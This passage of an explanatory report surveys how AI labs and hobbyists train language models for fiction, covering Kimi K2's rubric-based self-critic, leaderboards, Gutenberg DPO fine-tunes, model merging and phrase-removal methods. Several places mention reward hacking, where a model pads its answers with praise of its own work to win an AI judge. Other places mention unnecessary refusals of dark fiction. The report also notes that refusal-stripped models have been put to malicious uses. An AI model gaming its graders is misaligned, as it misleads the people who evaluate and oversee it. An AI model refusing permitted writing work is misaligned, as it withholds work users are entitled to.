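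Five weeks after the admission, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) compares a poem by the new model with one by GPT-5.2, both about a Philadelphia mailman on the day he retires. GPT-5.2 introduces its version as "a compact poem with a quiet emotional punch" and ends with the man leaving "a life built one small delivery at a time". In GPT-5.3's version, he has carried other people's "births, apologies, court summons, postcards with beaches he never saw". OpenAI says the older poem relies more on sentiment and abstraction, and the newer one on observed detail.

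The postcards are an improvement, but the newer poem still compares the closing mailbox to a door that is "finally, quietly shut", and then adds a mailbox emoji. OpenAI chose both poems, gave no test results for writing and didn't explain what had changed in training. The comparison shows what OpenAI now considers better writing, but not how often GPT-5.3 achieves it.

OpenAI gave writing a small place in its launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. InfoQ (2026) lists the model's priorities as computer use, coding, professional work, science and cybersecurity, and the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims leadership in much the same areas. Sudowrite, which sells writing software to novelists, tried the model on fiction. Its *New AI Model* (2026) reports that the prose in early tests was "a bit more human" than that of earlier GPT models. Sudowrite sells access to Astra, so it has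 a reason to be positive, but it also said it still had a lot to learn about how the model handled long fiction.

### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how to use reinforcement learning for tasks such as creative writing, where a program can't check the answer. DeepSeek had cited reward hacking as a reason not to rely on AI judges for training its R1 model. In *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Drew Breunig argues that Moonshot made progress by accepting an imperfect judge and giving it written criteria, or rubrics.

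The judge is Kimi K2 itself. Moonshot first taught the model to judge during SFT, using public and in-house collections of preferences. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs according to the rubrics. The published ones are:

| Rubric | What the critic looks for |
|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | Brevity, no unnecessary detail, and one clear answer when the user expects a choice |
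| Conversational fluency | Natural dialogue, useful observations and a suitable tone |
| Objective interaction | A neutral manner, without flattery or remarks about the request |
| No initial praise | The response must not open by complimenting the user or the question |
| No explicit justification | The response must not explain why it is good |

None of these is a standard for fiction, and some would harm it. A story consists largely of detail that a busy reader could do without, and many good endings don't give one clear answer. Moonshot also warns that the rubrics may favour confident responses when a subject is ambiguous or subjective. Its staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request, possibly including literary ones, but the report omits them. The critic can also weigh the rubrics against its own judgment.

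The last rubric is easier to connect with good fiction. It blocks a form of reward hacking that Jia and colleagues saw, in which a model pads its responses with explanations of how well it has done. The critic could still overrate a story for other reasons.

Moonshot tries to keep the critic accurate by continually training it on tasks with checkable answers. The idea is that learning to recognise correct proofs will also make a model better at judging other work. This is doubtful for fiction, since Jia and colleagues found that a good general judge can still be a poor judge of creative writing. Moonshot's announcement on Kimi's website gives a research report as its example of work without a checkable answer, but a critic can at least verify the facts in a research report.

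The training rule tries to make the following difference as small as possible for each response *y*:

(r(y) − r̄ − τ log(π(y)/π_old(y)))²

Here r(y) is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt, π_old is the model before the update, and τ limits how far one update can go. Ideally, each update multiplies the odds of a better story against a worse one by exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. The formula for the optimum in ordinary preference training is similar, but it compares the model with a fixed version instead of the previous one. If the critic kept the same preference for *n* rounds, the odds would grow by a factor of exp(nΔ/τ). If Δ/τ is 0.1, one round raises the odds by about 11%, and fifty rounds would multiply them by almost 150.

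Moonshot counteracts early narrowing by using a high temperature at the start of training, so that the model produces more unusual responses, and then lowering it. This variety helps the model find good responses during training, but Moonshot wants the finished model to be stable and consistent. Two other parts of the training could also affect fiction. Moonshot mixes in hand-picked examples of good responses so that the model doesn't forget them, and its safety training includes attempts to extract harmful material through role-play and literary narratives. Training against those attempts could make the model more likely to avoid dark stories, although Kimi K2 came third in Yi and colleagues' ranking for playing villains.

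Kimi K2 won 85% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge. It also ranked fifth overall on Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 human votes on all kinds of requests. Neither result isolates the effect of the self-critic, since Moonshot doesn't report creative-writing scores for a version trained without it. However, Moonshot released Kimi K2's base model, so other researchers could compare its stories with the final model's at a much larger scale than most existing studies.

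### Anthropic and the fiction companies

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, emphasising software engineering, knowledge work, vision, memory and life sciences. Sudowrite's *New AI Model* (2026), a September announcement about the model's successor, Fable 5.1, calls Fable 5 a recent favourite among Sudowrite's fiction authors. Its popularity suggests that a model can appeal to novelists even if its maker doesn't advertise it for fiction, although Anthropic may have worked on the model's writing without saying so.

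Anthropic promised that Fable 5.1 would use fewer stock phrases and follow writing instructions more closely. Testers at Every, a technology publication, noticed fewer signs of AI prose, but the model still regularly wrote more words than they asked for. Anthropic also reported fewer unnecessary refusals. Sudowrite expected this to help with stories that contain violence or other dark material, but it hadn't yet tested the model on long fiction.

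Novelcrafter found that another recent Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, followed style instructions for a few hundred words and then drifted back towards its own voice, even with a style guide written specially for it. The model also tended to explain things that readers could work out for themselves. Writing in short sections helped, but took more work and more tokens. This is one tester's experience, but it suggests that a short sample can make a model look better suited to writing a novel than it is.

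Sudowrite and a competitor, NovelAI, also offer their own models. Sudowrite markets Muse specifically for fiction, and NovelAI built its 2024 model Erato from the base version of Meta's Llama 3, so it continues a writer's text. Specialised companies have good reason to put fiction first, but they have far less money for pretraining and depend on larger companies for much of their technology. Sudowrite's *Faster, Better, Smarter* (2024) describes how the company added OpenAI's November 2024 update of GPT-4o to its main writing tools within a week. Sudowrite's authors were later enthusiastic about Fable 5, which suggests that general models remain strong competitors even among customers who could choose a specialised one. However, some customers may choose general models for planning or continuity rather than for their sentences.

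### Who judges the leaderboards?

AI companies and newsletters often cite the EQ-Bench Creative Writing leaderboard. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model responds three times to each of 32 prompts. An AI judge scores the 96 pieces against a rubric and also compares models in pairs to produce an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess.

In mid-2026, AI Marketing Insights' *This Fable Is Nonfiction* reported ratings of 2189 for Claude Fable 5, 2184 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2028 for GPT-5.5. If these ratings follow the standard Elo formula, the judge would prefer Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 about 72% of the time, but would prefer it to Opus 4.7 only 51% of the time. The figures predate GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, and they exclude Google's Gemini 4.

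LLM Stats ranks a different model first, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a rating of 1722. Its list covers only 13 models and mixes Elo ratings with percentage scores, so its order means little. Even the original ratings share the weaknesses of AI judges, which can rate ornate nonsense highly. Chatbot Arena avoids this by using human voters, but they are ordinary users comparing single responses. NC-Bench's word test requires no literary judgment, but a story that avoids every word on its list can still be dull.

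A high rank on EQ-Bench is decent evidence that a model can write a competent short piece, but not that readers would finish a novel it wrote or that its stories would differ from one another over many attempts.

### Too little effort or the wrong kind of training?

Altman explains GPT-5.2's writing by saying that OpenAI worked on other things. There are commercial reasons to believe this. Lambert argues that most of the money in AI is outside literary writing, that nobody will ever read most of what AI agents write, and that literary prose would be worse for most of his own uses of AI. A company whose customers have similar needs would neglect fiction even if improving it were technically easy.

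Neglect of literary writing most obviously explains why models would fail to improve at it. It can also explain why they get worse, if each new model goes through post-training again and loses good prose unless somebody works to keep it. But the decline could have a more direct cause. For example, coding and reasoning tasks could teach the model a dense, technical style that spreads to everything else it writes.

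Lambert believes that more effort alone won't solve the problem, because existing post-training works against good prose. He thinks a great AI writer would need a new process from start to finish, designed to give it a strong personality. He expects someone to try this eventually, but doesn't expect the resulting model to match the best human writers within a few years.

If companies have only neglected literary writing, trying harder with their usual methods should improve it, but if the training itself is at fault, more of it could make the prose smoother and emptier. GPT-5 fits the second explanation better, because OpenAI named writing as a priority and Heilig still found nonsense in the model's writing. Kimi K2's published rubrics show how this could happen, since a critic that applied them strictly to fiction would teach the model to cut detail and resolve ambiguity.

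The idea that skill in coding necessarily damages fiction has less support. Kimi K2 was strong at coding and had a good reputation for creative writing, and Fable 5, whose launch emphasised software, went on to lead an AI-judged fiction leaderboard. Karouzos and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks hardly changed the stories their small models wrote. The effect might be larger in a frontier model trained on coding for much longer.

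Altman's answer about GPT-5.2 is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because he knows how the company divided its effort. It is also evidence that users can like a newer, more capable model's prose less than an older model's. The reason is unclear, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.5 differ in pretraining, size and post-training, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that changes one of these at a time. Altman was also talking about readability, which is a poor guide to the quality of fiction. For example, ChatPRD found Fable 5's technical writing hard to use because the detail overwhelmed the structure, but the model was popular with novelists who use Sudowrite.

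A quick recovery would have supported Altman's explanation by suggesting that the problem was only a lack of attention. GPT-5.3 Instant may have been that recovery, but OpenAI's published evidence that the model is better at creative writing is the mailman poem. OpenAI also compared it with GPT-5.2 rather than with GPT-4.5, the model Altman had hoped to beat.

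## What have hobbyists' fine-tunes shown?

Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba let anyone download some of their models. Hobbyists train these models further for fiction and share the results on Hugging Face, a website for publishing models and data. Some work in teams with sponsored hardware. Others are beginners. The maker of *goated software^^*, a 2026 fine-tune meant to avoid stock phrases, admits to being neither a mathematician nor a professional coder. Most hobbyists start from a chat model, so their work can show whether more training changes the default style, but not how a model would write without post-training.

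### What people ask for

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. An AI model classified 34% of the conversations as involving fiction. About half of the fiction was fan fiction, and 27% was sexually explicit.

Two percent of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user lowers fiction's share to 7.1%. The service was free and required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted explicit material.

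The most prolific user began almost the same story thousands of times. In most versions Natsuki, a schoolgirl from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, unexpectedly goes into labour. The conversations come from WildChat, which Olmo 3's developers also used, so this user is probably why they had to limit the number of prompts about Natsuki.

Gupta and colleagues suspect that many users enjoy reading endless variations on one story, and argue that predictability isn't necessarily a fault in genres such as erotica. Someone who wants the same romance with a new ending may be happy with a model that a literary editor would reject. They also argue that researchers should test models with realistic prompts. The median opening request for fiction was 103 words long, far more detailed than "write a story".

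### Role-play and adventure games

Many hobbyists train models on role-play, in which the user and the model take turns writing a scene. Anthracite, a volunteer team, made *magnum-v1-72b* by training a Qwen chat model on 55 million tokens of role-play. The team wanted to reproduce the prose of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, and it included Claude's writing in the training data for a later version, *magnum-v2-123b*. Anthracite was therefore replacing one chat model's style with another's, which makes sense only if some post-trained models write well.

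The team published the first model's scores for mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, but none for fiction. The team chose the later version by trying it and comparing it with others, and decided against another training run that would have cost $600.

Latitude, the company behind the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, trains models to let players fail. OpenRouter's *LatitudeGames* (2025) describes Latitude's Wayfarer Large model as offering stakes and consequences that preference-trained models often avoid. AI Dungeon recommends a smaller Wayfarer model to players who want an "overly pessimistic world". That may suit a dangerous game, but a novelist needs a model that lets characters succeed or fail as the story requires.

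### Human novels against AI prose

The "Gutenberg" fine-tunes are named after Project Gutenberg, a free online library of out-of-copyright books. Each training pair contains a passage from a novel and an AI-written passage for the same prompt. The human passage is always labelled as the better one, so no judge has to compare the two. DPO then trains the model towards the human passage.

This kind of fine-tuning takes very little data or equipment. The original dataset, used for nbeerbower's *mistral-nemo-gutenberg-12B-v3*, has only 918 pairs. The same hobbyist trained *mistral-nemo-gutenberg2-12B-test* on a single consumer graphics card. The reported scores for that model are on general tests such as mathematics rather than on stories.

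nbeerbower's *Inkling-Gutenberg-DPO* applies the method to a much larger model, Thinking Machines' Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. It used 3,719 pairs. Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which training had shifted the model towards the human passage, rose from about 50% to 100%.

A perfect score mostly means that the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart. Old novels differ from AI prose in vocabulary, punctuation and period as well as in quality, and DPO trains the model on all of these differences. nbeerbower warns that the model may use old-fashioned language in historical settings and advises users to test its modern prose themselves.

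The final reward margin was 21.03, with β at 0.1. In DPO, the margin is normally β times the change in the log odds of the preferred passage against the rejected one, so

change in log odds = 21.03 / 0.1 ≈ 210

This multiplies the odds by about 10^91. The figure is so large because it covers whole passages. If both passages were 1,000 tokens long, it would be a relative shift of about 23% per token. That is still a large shift, and the resulting model gets stuck repeating itself if it always picks the most likely next word.

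The published sample is a novel opening, written on request, about a lighthouse keeper's last night. The keeper, Silas, climbs to the lantern "carrying only one match he never intended to strike". The sentence has a confident rhythm, but the match is the kind of neat symbolic gesture that people dislike in ordinary AI fiction.

The hobbyist nbeerbower did not use an AI judge's votes to choose the pairs for *Inkling-Gutenberg-DPO-LoRA*. nbeerbower explains that the prompts were reconstructed from existing novels, so a judge may prefer the AI passage only because it follows the prompt more closely.

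A newer dataset, *Kadenz DPO*, seems to pair passages that are much more alike. In one pair, the prompt is a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* and the preferred answer is Jane Austen's continuation. The rejected passages are about as long as the preferred ones, and the dataset lists between 2 and 14 edits for each pair. If the rejected passage is Austen's text with a few changes, a model can't succeed just by learning to write old-fashioned prose.

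### Merging models

Hobbyists can also combine two fine-tunes without any more training. In the simplest kind of merge, each parameter of the new model is a weighted average:

merged = (1 − t) × model A + t × model B

With *t* at 0.5, both models count equally. This can work when the two are fine-tunes of the same original model, because most of their parameters are still similar.

Sam Paech, an independent researcher, made *Darkest muse v1* by merging two fine-tunes of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One, Quill, was trained on late 19th- and early 20th-century books and has a spare style. The other, Delirium, is grotesque and full of unusual metaphors. According to Featherless' *Delirium v1* (2024), it also repeats concepts and can't handle positive or romantic themes. PromptLayer's *Darkest-muse-v1* lists avoiding "excessive positivity bias" among the merged model's strengths, but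 Delirium itself seems too negative.

Paech's Darkest Muse scored near the top of the creative-writing leaderboard on EQ-Bench, which Paech also created. There is no sign that Paech trained the model to exploit the benchmark's AI judge, but the judge may overrate dense, strange metaphors.

Another merge reached first place with a score of 82.64. According to PromptLayer's *Gemma-2-Ataraxy-9B*, it combines a Gutenberg fine-tune with a version of Gemma that Princeton researchers gave extra preference training. Its success doesn't support the idea that less preference training always produces better fiction, at least by this judge's standards.

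Training on stories doesn't always change the prose much either. MRockatansky, who merged three fine-tunes of Gemma 4 to make *Anthology 31B*, says that one of them writes much like the original model, "for better or worse".

### Removing stock phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough measurements, in *Antislop*. They had each model write 2,000 pieces, then looked for words and phrases that were much more common than in human writing. The combination "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common in Gemma 3's pieces as in human writing.

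Their first remedy works while the model is writing. When a banned phrase appears, the program returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The setting *s* controls the strength of the ban. At 0.2, it divides the probability by 100. In an essay on tapestry weaving, the probability of "tapestry" might fall from 99% to about 1%. If the next candidate, "mural", has a probability of only 0.05%, the program still keeps "tapestry". With 1,000 banned patterns, the program produced text 69% more slowly in the researchers' tests.

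Their second remedy, final token preference optimization (FTPO), trains the model to avoid the phrases. When a story has reached the word "Princess", for example, the training makes "Elara" less likely to come next and makes several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", more likely. It stops raising an alternative once that name is far enough ahead of "Elara", and it penalises changes to the model's scores for the rest of the vocabulary. The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B.

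| Training | Patterns banned | Reduction (%) | Writing quality (0–100) | Long-story score | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the phrases than DPO and did far less damage. But removing nine tenths of the phrases barely changed the quality score. Either the AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, didn't penalize them much, or the stories had more serious faults. Paech and colleagues used no human raters and encourage others to repeat the quality tests with people.

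Making several alternatives more likely at once should also reduce the risk that another overused name replaces a banned one. The variety score is a weak check on this, though, because it would hardly change if the same new name replaced every Elara.

The maker of *Gemma-4-31B-StyleTune* reports 60% fewer clichés after training only one of the model's 834 blocks of parameters, the final one, which turns the model's internal calculations into word choices. Paech and colleagues trained only the same block in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that training easily damaged, and removed 66% of the banned patterns. Much of the stock phrasing therefore seems adjustable at the last step, though a change there is less likely to give a model new plots.

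### Do models that refuse less write better dark fiction?

Some people alter released models so that they no longer refuse requests. Such a model might write the scene in which Pryce breaks the baker's fingers when the original model would have refused. That helps a novelist who couldn't get the scene at all, but it doesn't necessarily make the scene good. The altered model may still use clichés, such as the baker's heart hammering against his ribs, or add sentimental moments, such as Pryce crying about his father.

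No one seems to have published a blind comparison of dark stories by the same model before and after its refusals were removed. Refusal probably isn't the main problem, since the models in Yi and colleagues' role-play test struggled even with selfish characters, whom a model seldom has reason to refuse to play. Delirium did become darker, but it was trained on a particular kind of writing, not just to stop refusing.

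Removing refusals is therefore most likely to produce more explicit fiction in much the same voice. Some readers want that, and Gupta and colleagues note that limits on explicit content can break some users' immersion in a story. Removing refusals might also make the writing less evasive in scenes the model would already produce, but that needs testing.

The change extends beyond fiction, so the model may also help with real crimes. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud and writing malware. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that people can use and modify downloaded models without the original developer's oversight.

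### A study that others can repeat

Most of these fine-tunes come with a description, a few samples and perhaps a leaderboard score. Mercity's *Diversity-aware post-training for creative story generation (Qwen3-4B)* is much better documented, with the code, the trained models, 16,000 scored stories and a log of mistakes and retracted claims. The project used a single consumer graphics card, and the AI judge cost 84 cents for one complete training run.

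Mercity trained one version of a small Qwen chat model for quality alone and another for both quality and difference from other stories for the same prompt. A story earned credit for being different only if the judge gave it at least 5 for quality. The final test used 30 new prompts, with 16 stories per prompt. The diversity measure ranged from 1, if all 16 stories were identical, to 16, if all were completely different.

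| Model | Quality | Diversity (1–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 6.47 | 1.89 |
| Trained for quality | 6.72 | 1.96 |
| Trained for quality and difference | 6.86 | 2.08 |

Mercity correctly reports that the second version gained 2.9 times as much diversity as the first, but even the larger gain was small. Sixteen stories went from being about as varied as 1.9 completely different stories to about as varied as 2.1.

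The gains are also uncertain. Based on how much diversity varied between prompts in Mercity's larger collection, the standard error of a difference between two models would be roughly 0.08. The gain of 0.07 from training for quality could therefore easily be chance, while the gain of 0.19 is less likely to be. Comparing models on the same prompts may make the test more precise, but it doesn't show how much the results would change if Mercity repeated the training. The evidence that rewarding difference also improved quality is weaker still, because the quality-only version's score rose more during training, by 0.30 compared with 0.24. Mercity also planned to test DivPO but hadn't trained those versions.

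The study's finding about AI judges is based on far more data, 15,870 stories. The judge's novelty score correlated at 0.80 with its own quality score and at only 0.06 with how much a story actually differed from the others. A developer who rewarded that novelty score would mostly be rewarding quality a second time.

An earlier, partial training run also showed that the stories were similar in tone. Between 92% and 95% contained solemn or mournful vocabulary, while about 15% contained comic vocabulary. The solemn words appeared even when the prompt asked for comedy. Many hobbyists try to make models' writing darker, but this model's comedy needed more improvement.
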